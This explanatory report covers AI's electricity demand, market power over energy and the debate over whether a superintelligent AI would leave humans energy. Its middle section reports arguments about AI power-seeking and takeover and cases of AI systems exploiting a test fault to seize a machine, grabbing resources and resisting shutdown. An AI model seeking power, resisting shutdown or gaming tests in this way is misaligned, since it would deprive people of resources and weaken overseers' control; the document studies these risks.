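The index can't be higher than 100 times the largest owner's percentage share. If the biggest owner of American power plants had 100 GW, or 8% of the total, the index would be at most 800. US authorities consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and a 90% share alone would contribute 8,100 to the index for that market. By this measure, nobody is near a monopoly of electricity, though chip manufacturing is close to being one.

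Money would not be the main obstacle to changing that. Google's chief executive said the company would spend $185 billion on AI-related investment in 2026. At the Rhode Island plant's price per gigawatt, this would buy 158 GW, about 13% of American capacity. But prices would rise as Google bought plants, and regulators have to approve large purchases. Constellation had to agree to sell several plants before it could buy its competitor Calpine.

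An owner with a small share of national capacity can still control firm capacity that one region cannot replace. Talen Energy sold more than 10 GW in PJM's latest capacity auction, about 7% of the total (Talen Energy, 2026). PJM was already 6.8 GW short, so it could not have replaced that capacity. An owner in this position could set its own price if the rules allowed it. PJM largely prevents this by capping the price and requiring existing plants to take part in the auction.

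Power producers can also sell capacity privately, outside the auction. In *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement*, Talen Energy announced in November 2026 that an unnamed buyer would pay about $100 million a year for capacity from 2029 to 2036. That is $365 per megawatt-day, 12% above the latest auction price. The buyer expects firm capacity to stay scarce and can afford to reserve it years ahead. A small town's utility might struggle to do the same.

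Connections to the grid are even easier to capture. Marciniak writes that data centres in West London took up so much of the local network's capacity that some housing developers were told in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for electricity. Population growth and other new demand contributed to the shortage. But the data centre companies got their capacity without buying any power plants, because the network gave it to whoever asked first. In Ireland, connection contracts already signed could raise data centres' share of electricity demand from 22% in 2024 to 31% in 2034.

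An AI company could also gain control through the supply of equipment. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and some buyers face waits of more than five years. By reserving several years of production, an AI company could decide who gets to build gas plants, and this would cost a fraction of what it would take to buy the existing plants.

### Energy as a hold on AI

The owner of a power plant can also gain control over an AI company. A 1 GW data centre costs about $30 billion to build and is very hard to move. If it depends on a single plant that charges 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the plant's owner could demand many times that price once the chips are in place, because running them could be worthwhile at any price up to about $1.79. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It helps explain why AI companies sign contracts that last into the 2040s or buy their own generation,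 even if they don't want to control anyone else's supply. The danger is smaller on a large grid, where AI companies can buy from many plants and regulators limit what the company that owns the power lines can charge.

A government has more direct control over a data center's power. A gigawatt site is impossible to hide, and the state can order the utility to disconnect it. Backup generators typically have enough diesel for a day or two, and an on-site gas plant needs a pipeline that the state can close. The state can also set conditions before a site opens. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining and can charge customers who conceal it. Distinguishing the training of a powerful AI model from ordinary cloud computing would be harder, because both can run on the same chips.

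Cutting the power stops the computers without destroying the model. Its owner can keep copies elsewhere, and a model that took hundreds of megawatts to train may run on a few racks. A government that can cut the power can therefore restrict large training runs and services with millions of users more easily than it can restrict a single copy.

The hold also weakens with time. An AI company that loses a 1 GW site can't replace it within months, but over several years it can build in another country that wants the investment. A company cut off by TSMC would have far fewer alternatives. In Abu Dhabi, the US government has the stronger position until the chips arrive. After that, the UAE could threaten to switch off the campus or take it over. But AI chips become outdated within a few years, and the UAE would need American approval for the next generation.

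## Would a superintelligent AI leave humans any energy?

Governments can cut off a data centre's power, but that may not work against a superintelligence. Some AI researchers expect such a system to protect its own power supply and then take everyone else's, regardless of who legally owned the plants. To do this, the AI would need only a goal, the ability to plan, and no reason to care whether people had enough energy. It would not have to hate people or want to rule them.

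### Why almost any goal calls for energy

In an early version of this argument, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) reasoned that an AI that chooses the actions most likely to meet its goals will try to improve itself and acquire resources, almost whatever those goals are. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a hypothetical robot whose only aim is to win chess games against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power and money would help it win, so it also has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

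Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to get resources by trade, manipulation, theft or force, and to move quickly to get them before others do. He also expects them to develop better energy sources, such as solar and fusion. Their pursuit of resources could therefore increase the energy supply and still leave people with none. He thinks an AI will act on these "drives" unless its goals contradict them, so he recommends giving AI cooperative goals and supporting those goals with laws.

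*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) divides the argument into two claims. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI isn't necessarily kind. The second is that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks even a modest goal could lead to unlimited demand for resources. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips could make them, then keep checking them for mistakes. Suppose each check cuts the chance of an unnoticed mistake by 90%. After 20 checks, another one gains almost nothing, but still more than zero. If the AI gives up nothing by using more resources and has nothing better to do, it keeps checking. With gains that small, though, even a faint preference for leaving people alone would stop it.

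Carlsmith (2021) gives a more careful version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what they could do with power. He argues that if such a system plans in pursuit of a goal its designers didn't intend, we should by default expect it to seek power they didn't intend either. He lists energy among the resources it might want.

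Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. He describes an AI that runs an electricity grid and schemes to send all the power to one town. It might never consider taking over anything else, perhaps because its training discouraged such plans. He doubts this would be easy to arrange, because the AI would have to keep overlooking plans it could recognize as workable.

Critics object that plenty of intelligent people have little interest in power. Carlsmith replies that few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, how much an AI takes depends partly on how easily it can take it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

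### What AI systems have done so far

Carlsmith's main experimental example is a game of hide-and-seek between two teams of simulated agents, which OpenAI trained in a world of movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but rewarded neither team for touching the objects. Both teams learned to take control of the objects anyway. The hiders even took a resource they had little use for, locking away ramps so that the seekers couldn't use them to climb over walls.

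More capable systems have also found unexpected ways to reach a goal. In a security test, OpenAI had an early version of its o1 model try to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A fault in the test stopped the program from starting. The model found another fault that let it control the test machine, and started a new copy of the program that handed over the text. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, reports in *Help keep AI under human control* that some of the most advanced AI agents resisted being shut down even when they were instructed not to resist.

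None of these systems tried to obtain energy. Today's models get electricity along with the computers they run on, so a model trying to get more electricity would probably look for more computers rather than a power plant. The experiments support the first step of the argument, that a system trained towards a goal may take control of whatever helps it reach that goal. They are weak evidence about whether a much more capable system would take a country's electricity.

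### "Monopolize all energy sources"

Palisade Research has made a much stronger claim, that any group of agents, once it is advanced enough, "will monopolize all energy sources". Everyone else would lose access to sunlight, coal, oil, gas and the Earth's underground heat. A reader called Milan W quoted this supporting statement in a reply to a bounty offer. In September 2024, *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs* (benwr and Ladish, 2024) offered at least $20 each for the best evidence for and against 21 of the organisation's beliefs about AI.

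Milan W objected that even a superintelligence faces physical limits and opportunity costs. A robot seizing an oil field can't build solar collectors at the same time. If collectors in orbit produce more energy for the same work, the AI may leave the oil field alone, much as people don't fight ants for their food. Monopolising sunlight on Earth would be especially laborious, because the AI would have to cover the planet's 510 million square kilometres or stop everyone else from using solar panels.

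Milan W thinks this may well protect human energy sources "at least for a while", and pictures an AI that cares a little about people and so ends up taking everything except Earth. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, explains why an AI that didn't care at all would have no reason to spare Earth. An AI can use both the Sun and the Earth, as long as each source provides more energy than it takes to collect. Opportunity cost matters less as the AI builds more robots. Early on, opportunity cost could even favour taking human supplies, because the world's power plants are already running and collectors in orbit have yet to be built.

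Soares, who works on AI risk, points out that living things are a source of energy too. He recalls an old calculation that burning the plants and animals on a square metre of land releases about ten times the energy that the land receives from sunlight in a day. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. People use that much energy in about 45 years, but the Sun gives it off in around 50 microseconds. That energy would be valuable to an AI that was just starting to expand, but nearly worthless to one that already had the Sun's output.

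### The sunlight argument

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) disputes the view of some technology optimists that the size of the Solar System will protect us, because an AI with so much energy available would have no use for Earth's. He considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm) and asks what it would lose by leaving a gap for Earth.

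Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with area π*R*², where *R* is the planet's radius. At Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with area 4π*d*². Earth's share is

π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The AI would give up less than half a billionth of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a French businessman worth $170 billion at the time, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he doesn't send $77 to everyone who asks, because being able to afford a gift isn't a reason to make it.

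Yudkowsky adds that people wouldn't need a large Solar System if an AI did care about them. A human body runs on about 100 W, so eight billion people need 800 GW, roughly a quarter of the world's average electricity use. That covers only the energy people get from food. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate that a decent life for everyone in 2050 would take another 149 EJ a year, or 4.7 TW. That is still a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

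The argument works as a reply to the optimists, because an AI wouldn't have a reason to leave people their sunlight just because doing so would use up little of its energy supply. But to conclude that people will lose their sunlight, we also have to assume that some AI will want all of the Sun's energy and won't care about people at all.

Yudkowsky defends the first assumption by arguing that companies will keep building more persistent AI systems, because a system that keeps trying solves harder problems and makes more money than one that gives up. He cites o1's behaviour in the security test. He also argues that if there are many superintelligences, only one of them has to want the whole Sun, and that an easygoing AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work. *On Eating the Sun* predicts that competing AIs will turn the Sun into machines unless they agree not to, because an AI with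 more machines has an advantage over its rivals.

But persistence at a task is different from seeking unlimited energy. Yudkowsky's other example is Stockfish, a chess program that contests every pawn but does nothing outside the game. An AI that runs companies or laboratories would have no such clear boundary, and nobody knows whether training can give it one.

### How a swarm of collectors would darken Earth

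*Welfare Biology and AI* (Drescher, 2026) estimates how quickly Earth would lose its sunlight, using a 2013 design by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. In this design, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into mirrors that collect sunlight at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers the mining and launching of the next, and each cycle takes five years. The whole process takes 31 years, with most of the growth at the end.

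| Year of construction | Sunlight reaching Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 to 27 | Essentially unchanged |
| 28 | Down by a few percent |
| 29 to 31 | Falls to almost nothing |

Losing even 10% of its sunlight would be disastrous for Earth, probably cooling it by more than 10°C in the long run, which is more than it has warmed since the last ice age. With no sunlight, plants could not grow and the surface would freeze within months, according to Drescher, while the oceans would take centuries to freeze.

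The 31-year estimate comes from an untested design that assumes factories can build more factories without human help. Faster machines would shorten the schedule, and any serious obstacle on Mercury would lengthen it. The general pattern is more reliable than the dates, because exponential growth happens mostly at the end, so someone watching only the sunlight would notice no change for most of the construction.

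Drescher also calculates how much sunlight the builders would give up to spare Earth. Because Earth moves around the Sun, a fixed gap would line up with it only briefly each year. The builders could leave a whole ring around the Sun empty, which she puts at 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the collecting area. (She describes this as about one hundred-thousandth, but it is one part in 25,000.) Or they could use engines to move the collectors aside as Earth passes, which would cut the loss to about Yudkowsky's figure.

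Both gaps are much too small, because the calculation treats the Sun as a point. The Sun is a disc as seen from Earth, and a gap as narrow as Drescher's ring would reveal only a thin strip of it, giving Earth less than 1% of its normal light. A swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 km across to show Earth the whole disc. Most of the light passing through that gap would miss Earth, so the swarm would lose far more than Earth receives, unless more collectors beyond Earth's orbit caught the rest.

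| How the swarm spares Earth | Share of the Sun's output lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Gap moves with Earth, and outer collectors catch the light that misses it | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Gap moves with Earth, no outer collectors | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |
| Permanently empty ring, no outer collectors | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

Sparing Earth can therefore take as little energy as Yudkowsky says, but only if the AI makes some effort. The option that gives up the least energy also requires extra material and constant steering. Drescher notes that broken or drifting collectors would gradually block the light if nobody maintained the gap, so the AI would have to keep caring about sparing Earth for as long as the swarm existed.

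### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to give AI the goals its makers intend, replied beneath Soares's essay that a low cost matters a great deal if an AI cares about people even slightly. Suppose sparing humanity costs a share *c* of the AI's resources, and the AI would give up a share *w* to keep people alive. It spares them if

*w* > *c*

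With *c* at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a *w* of one billionth is enough for an AI to leave humans some energy. The AI Yudkowsky describes has a *w* of exactly zero, so it wouldn't leave them any, however small *c* is.

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI, he thinks, probably by closer to a month than a year. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a month of its output is about one part in 60 billion of what is left, which is within his range. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on protecting species they will never see and on honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks AI systems will probably have messy preferences too, and that some could easily include a little concern for the civilisation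 that built them.

Arnault is an awkward example for Yudkowsky. One reader pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, about 1.3 million times $77. Another thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Arnault gives to causes he has chosen, and that humanity is not an obvious choice for an AI. Earlier AI systems might have as good a claim on its generosity as people do.

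Soares doubts that slight concern would help. He thinks making an AI care a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it share human values completely. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about something rather like humans, but such an AI might replace people with an "improved" version that suited it better, just as conservationists might redesign nature to remove animal suffering. Another reader objected that keeping people alive could become more expensive. An AI that would pay $1 to keep someone alive might not pay for food, air and a protected home once it had started taking the planet apart.

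The inequality can also work against people. Because their survival would make so little difference to an AI's resources, a slight dislike of them, or a plan for Earth in particular, could decide their fate as easily as slight concern could. Christiano acknowledges this, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. Another commenter first estimated a 50% chance that more than 99% of people would die if AI systems with the wrong goals took over, and later lowered it to about 20%. These are personal guesses, and no experiment has measured *w* for any AI system.

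Survival wouldn't guarantee people much energy. An AI could keep everyone alive on food and very little else while still monopolising the energy supply.

### Could people trade or bargain for energy?

People might also trade with an AI for some energy, since comparative advantage can let both sides gain. Yudkowsky replies that comparative advantage doesn't make human work worth the sunlight that keeps people alive. Arnault would pay you $77 for a biscuit only if he wanted it and couldn't buy it for less elsewhere. An AI that could use the same sunlight to produce something it valued more would gain by taking the light. Trade protects the weaker side only if something stops the stronger side from taking what it wants.

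Christiano suggests a stranger kind of bargain. Suppose people keep control of AI after all and later build simulated worlds in which an AI seems to have defeated humanity. They reward any simulated AI that treats people well. A real AI that has just won can't be sure it isn't in one of these tests. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that it is, *r* the reward, and *c* the cost of sparing people if the world is real. It does better by sparing them if

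*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If the reward is a millionth of the Sun's output and *c* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, a *p* of 0.05% is enough. Other readers proposed similar bargains with distant superintelligences, which might refuse to trust an AI that had killed its creators, or with aliens who might trade for human beings.

These bargains require the AI to take very speculative possibilities seriously. A superintelligence might be able to tell a simulation from the real world, or might conclude that nobody would ever build the tests. Someone else could also build tests that reward the opposite behaviour. Soares finds this style of reasoning confused, though he thinks an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Keeping people only as stored data would hardly count as leaving them an energy supply.

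### An AI that declines more power

The economist Joshua Gans offers a reason for hope that doesn't depend on the AI's kindness. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a world without property rights, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants only to make paperclips begins with no strength. It can spend resources on becoming stronger, and it chooses the strength *y* that maximises

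resources held by everyone weaker than *y* − cost of reaching *y*

If every step up brings in more than it costs, the AI keeps going until it has everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI that specialises in the task. A specialist in gaining power would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would have a different goal, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources along with everyone else's. The paperclip AI can foresee this and has the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling AI, so it never switches the specialist on. It therefore lacks the power to take resources and has to trade for them.

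The answer depends on the assumption about specialists. Suppose the AI could gain 5 units of resources by trading, everyone else holds 100, and becoming strong enough to take those 100 would use up 20.

| What the paperclip AI does | Resources it has for paperclips |
|---|---|
| Trades and stays weak | 5 |
| Switches on a separate AI that seeks power | 0 |
| Becomes stronger itself and keeps its goal | 80 |

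Gans shows that the AI prefers the first row to the second. He acknowledges that he can't rule out the third, and that the original danger returns if an AI can grow stronger without changing its goal. Developers already improve models by training them further and can run many copies of the same model, so an AI may not need a specialist with different aims. But further training can change what a model pursues, so a cautious AI might still have some of the worry Gans describes. Bostrom makes the related point that an AI with no rivals might avoid developing technologies that could threaten its stability.

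The restraint in the model applies only to AI systems, so a person, company or government could still switch on an AI designed to gain power. Gans also concludes that people can't end up worse off if AI systems have to trade, but voluntary trade doesn't guarantee that. In Korinek and Stiglitz's scenario, machines buy everything they use and still price people out of energy.

### Whether Earth comes first

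Much of the disagreement about whether sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's energy comes from imagining different stages of the AI's expansion. The table compares the 4.7 TW needed for everyone to have a decent life with the energy supply an AI could control at each stage.

| Energy the AI controls | Amount | Share needed for a decent life for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| All the energy people use now | 14 TW | 35% |
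| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 175,000 TW | 0.003% |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | About one part in 80 trillion |

Christiano's argument about slight concern applies to the last row. An AI in the first row would have to give up about a third of its energy, and it would not do that if it had only a faint preference for human survival. The dangerous period may therefore come while the AI is still building its industry with energy from Earth, long before any swarm blocks the sunlight. Christiano thinks pollution and heat from very rapid industrial growth are a more likely threat to people than a Dyson sphere.

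The AI's margin of power over everyone else matters most in this period. Christiano argues that if several AI systems are fighting, one that gains a few days by taking human power plants might win a much larger share of everything later. A weak AI might also kill people because it had no safer way to stop them from resisting. Soares expects less fighting because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. But he thinks that AI would have another reason to attack, unrelated to energy, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival.

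The researcher Carl Shulman replied that an AI with a large lead could guard against this by assigning several AI police to every person, which he estimated would take at most a modest multiple of the energy a human body uses. An Nvidia H100 chip draws 700 W, so one per person would use seven times as much power as that person's body. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues projected for chips, the same computing power would need only 3.4 W. A very strong AI could therefore leave people alone without giving up much energy, if it wanted to. An AI only slightly stronger than its opponents would have more reason to take their power plants, but people would also have a better chance of stopping it.

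## Does AI's demand push energy technology forward?

Companies already want more electricity for AI than many grids can deliver, and they are paying for new ways to produce it. If this spending makes energy cheaper or more plentiful, people who never use AI could benefit too.

The economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A high price also rewards anyone who finds a better way to produce the input, so scarce electricity could lead to more efficient chips and better power plants.

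### Energy prices and patents

The oil crises of the 1970s, when energy prices rose sharply, are a good test of Hicks's idea. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded. He calculated each of 11 energy technologies' share of each year's successful domestic patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting wouldn't look like a rise in energy research. He also accounted for how much useful knowledge inventors had to build on, which he estimated from how often later patents cited earlier ones.

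Popp found that inventors responded quickly. Americans applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, as he recounts in Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*. Across the 11 technologies, the long-run elasticity was 0.354, so a doubling of energy prices would eventually multiply their share of patents by

2^0.354 ≈ 1.28

That is a rise of 28%, and about half of it would come within four years.

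But patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that inventors found the easier improvements first and then had less to gain from further research. In an early draft of the study, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), he also suggested that some of the first patents on new energy sources covered ideas that inventors already had and took "off the shelf" once prices made them worth selling.

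Data centres have raised prices much less than the oil crises did. The PJM monitor estimates that their effect on capacity prices raised the wholesale cost of power by about 11% in the first half of 2026. With Popp's elasticity, a nationwide rise of 11% would eventually increase the energy technologies' share of patents by less than 4%. If AI companies change energy technology, they will probably do it by paying for particular projects rather than by raising everyone's bills.

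Hicks's idea also fits the rapid fall in the energy AI needs per task, but scarce energy may not be the main cause. A program that does the same work with less computing saves chips as well as electricity, and chips cost far more.

### Learning curves

Energy technology also gets cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. A learning curve describes this with

cost of the *N*th unit = cost of the first × *N*^(−*b*)

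where a larger *b* means faster learning. Every time total production doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−*b*), which is the learning rate.

Solar panels are the best-known example. In today's money, they cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s and less than 40 cents in 2019. The world's solar capacity doubled about 21 times in between, which implies a learning rate of just under a quarter. Experience explains only part of the drop, because public research and cheaper silicon also lowered prices, and falling prices were themselves a reason to build more panels.

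AI's demand would do little to lower solar prices now. If solar supplied all of the extra 465 TWh that the IEA expected data centres to use between 2025 and 2030, it would take about 350 GW of panels. The world already has nearly 3,000 GW, so this would be about a sixth of a doubling of capacity and would make panels less than 5% cheaper.

A technology with only one working plant doubles its total production when someone builds a second. A few large buyers can therefore move a new technology much further down its learning curve than an established one.

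### What AI companies have signed up for

AI's demand could lead to more plants of existing kinds, earlier use of a new technology, or an invention that nobody would otherwise have made. Most of the well-known energy deals are for existing plants or for technologies that engineers were already developing.

| Project and buyer | Capacity | Date promised | Power by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane reactor restart, Pennsylvania (Microsoft) | 835 MW | 2027 | None |
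| Duane Arnold reactor restart, Iowa (Google) | 615 MW | 2029 | None |
| Kairos Power small reactors (Google) | 500 MW | 2030 to 2035 | None |
| X-energy small reactors (Amazon) | 5 GW | 2039 | None |
| Fervo geothermal, Nevada (Google) | 115 MW | About 2030 | 3.5 MW from an earlier pilot |
| Form Energy battery, Minnesota (Google) | 300 MW for 100 hours | Late 2020s | None |
| Helion fusion, Washington State (Microsoft) | 50 MW | 2028 | None |
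| Commonwealth Fusion plant, Virginia (Google) | 200 MW | Early 2030s | None |

Restarting a reactor adds supply, but with old technology. Together, Crane and Duane Arnold would generate about 12 TWh a year, or 2.5% of the expected growth in data centres' consumption by 2030. Few other closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart. A restart also doesn't always need an AI company. The owner of Palisades in Michigan set out to reopen it with a federal loan and contracts with rural electricity cooperatives.

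Small modular reactors produce up to about 300 MW each, and their developers hope to save money by making most of the parts in factories. The agreements for 45 GW of these reactors depend on conditions such as a working reactor at an acceptable price. Kauf distinguishes these agreements from firm contracts, most of which are for reactors that are already running.

Advanced geothermal plants may be closer to large-scale use. Fervo uses oil and gas industry methods to drill sideways into hot rock, crack it and pump water through. It cut the cost per well from $9.4 million to $4.8 million over the first few wells at its Cape Station project in Utah. Google bought the power from Fervo's earlier pilot in Nevada, which helped show that the method worked. But Fervo also found other customers, and most of Cape Station's planned 500 MW goes to Californian electricity suppliers.

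AI creates a special need for batteries because the power use of thousands of chips working on one task can rise and fall within seconds, faster than a gas plant can easily follow. The IEA therefore considers on-site batteries critical for the next generation of AI data centres, and says that with the right incentives they could also help the grid. Most are likely to be lithium-ion batteries, which car makers and utilities already use in huge numbers. Form Energy's battery, which releases energy as iron rusts and stores it by turning the rust back into iron, is a better example of AI money supporting a new technology.

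### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the Sun. Scientists have achieved it many times, but no device has produced more electricity than it consumed, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*. Microsoft still agreed in 2023 to buy 50 MW from Orion, a plant that the start-up Helion is building in Malaga, Washington.

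Helion's machines use magnets to squeeze plasma, a hot gas of charged particles, in short pulses. As the plasma expands, it changes the magnetic field and sends a current back into the machine's capacitors, so a plant would not need a steam turbine. Helion's seventh prototype, Polaris, reached 150 million °C in February 2026. The company says a commercial plant needs 250 to 300 million °C.

Helion has missed or weakened several of its targets. It once expected Polaris to produce net electricity, meaning more than it used, as early as 2024. In July 2025 it still planned to generate electricity from Polaris that year, according to S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025). The company has since replaced "net electricity" with "demonstrating electricity from fusion", according to Neuhauser's *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026). A machine that used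 100 units of electricity per pulse and recovered 90, one of them from fusion, would meet the new goal despite losing 10 units each time.

The promise to Microsoft has become vaguer too. In February 2026, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, told Fortune (2026) that the company was on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", though it had not begun to assemble the reactor. That summer another executive said there was "no universe" in which Orion would reach its full 50 MW in 2028. She said the contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028, which may not mean supplying electricity. In *The world's first fusion power plant*, Helion now promises only "initial operations" from 2028.

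Construction is going ahead. According to *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę* (Łysoń, 2026), Washington State granted Helion two licences in June, one for radioactive materials and one for air emissions, which allow it to start building the part of the plant that will house the generator. But the licences don't show that the machine will work. The French physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Karl Lackner, a German physicist, doubts that the fuel's nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it recovers electricity much more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that each pulse ends before the fuel cools.

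Tom Lyon, who studies corporate sustainability at the University of Michigan, calls Microsoft's contract a clever form of greenwashing. Helion has to pay penalties if it misses the deadline, so the contract is more than publicity. But the company says it is bringing its own power to the area even if fusion fails, so Microsoft doesn't depend on Helion.

OpenAI has reportedly discussed a much bigger purchase of up to 5 GW by 2030 and 50 GW by 2035, according to POWER's *OpenAI in Talks with Helion to Secure Fusion Energy*. That would take 100 plants of 50 MW each by 2030 and 1,000 by 2035. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is a large investor in Helion. He has left its board and says he will not take part in negotiations between the companies.

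Google's deal with Commonwealth Fusion Systems has a less ambitious date. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 MW, half the output of a plant planned for Virginia in the early 2030s. Commonwealth uses a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that physicists understand much better than Helion's design. Commonwealth first has to show with a smaller machine, SPARC, that the plasma can release more energy than is needed to heat it.

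Fusion has backers besides AI companies. In October 2026, the US government signed letters of intent to give Helion up to $175 million and Commonwealth up to $85 million for research on the semiconductors that control their machines, as OKDIARIO's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* reports.

### What is going up now

Many data centres are turning to gas while they wait for these technologies. Developers have proposed or begun 47 GW of on-site gas projects for American data centres, according to Kauf, slightly more than the 45 GW of conditional agreements for small modular reactors. Much of that gas capacity may never come online either. But OpenAI and xAI already run large sites on gas, while no data centre runs on a small modular reactor.

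The IEA forecasts up to 27 GW of on-site gas power in 2030. Running at 80% of full output, those plants would generate 189 TWh a year and emit about 76 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly 0.2% of the world's emissions from energy. They could run for decades. They do little to advance technology because gas turbines are already a mature product, and the main effect of the demand so far has been a shortage of turbines.

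For the grid as a whole, by contrast, the energy analyst Amory Lovins wrote in May 2025 that solar, wind and storage made up 93% of the capacity being added in the United States that year (Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*). Their share of new energy is smaller, because a gigawatt of solar panels produces perhaps a third as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of gas plants that run most of the time, and storage produces none. Still, a data centre that buys its power from the grid will draw on a growing supply of renewables, while one with its own gas plant may burn gas for as long as it operates.

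### The adaptation trap

More clean power doesn't necessarily mean less fossil fuel, because AI companies may respond by building more AI. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, study this with a model in which a government first decides how much renewable capacity to provide for AI. A developer then chooses how capable to make its AI, from 0 to the highest level possible at the time, 1. The energy needed for capability *x* is

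energy = *k* × *x*^(1 + *α*)

where *k* is the energy per unit of computing and *α* sets how steeply the need for computing rises. If *α* is 1, doubling the capability takes four times the energy.

The outcome depends on whether the value of AI grows faster than its energy use. An invented example, simpler than the paper's model, shows why. A developer can build nothing, a modest AI that uses 40 units of electricity and earns $380, or a frontier AI that uses 100 units. Clean electricity costs $2 a unit and fossil electricity costs $10. The frontier AI earns $960 in the middle column of the table and $700 in the right-hand column.

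| Clean supply | Frontier AI earns $960 | Frontier AI earns $700 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | Builds nothing | Builds nothing |
| 50 units | Frontier AI, with 50 units of fossil power | Modest AI, no fossil power |
| 100 units | Frontier AI, no fossil power | Frontier AI, no fossil power |

When the frontier AI earns $960, the first 50 units of clean power raise fossil use from zero to 50, because they make the project profitable but don't meet all its needs. When it earns $700, the extra fossil power is too expensive, so the developer builds only the modest AI until there is enough clean power for the frontier AI.

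Gui and Dai add climate change to this choice. AI can help people adapt, for example by improving weather forecasts and disaster response, so it becomes more valuable as the climate gets worse. If its value rises at least as fast as its energy use, the case for the most capable AI gets stronger even when fossil fuel supplies part of its power, so emissions continue. They call this the "adaptation trap". If energy use rises faster than value, the government can instead respond to worsening damage by building enough renewables for all of AI's needs.

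AI research can make the trap worse if it makes renewables cheaper, but not cheap enough to replace fossil power completely. The most capable AI would then become more attractive while still using some fossil power. Competition between developers can help by cutting their profits and making them more careful about energy costs, but not when the market for AI is very strong.

Today's AI companies probably resemble the $960 developer, since electricity is only about 7% of what a large site costs to own and run. But many could afford to run entirely on gas. If a site would open on gas anyway, every unit of clean power it gets replaces fossil fuel. The trap is more likely where turbines or grid connections are scarce and renewables make possible a project that also burns gas. Google's Meitner complex in Texas, which combines wind, solar and storage with gas, could be an example if it needed the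 renewables to go ahead.

The adaptation part of the argument is weaker. Much of the AI that helps with weather and disasters is small by industry standards. GraphCast, a forecasting model Google DeepMind released in 2023, can produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single chip. A government could get that benefit without supporting the largest data centres.

### If the demand does not appear

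Lovins worries that utilities will build far too much. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, but data centres used between 4% and 5% in 2024. Many officials believed the forecast, and Lovins writes that investors lost money on hundreds of power plants nobody needed. He thinks AI could lead to hundreds of billions of dollars of unnecessary plants and power lines.

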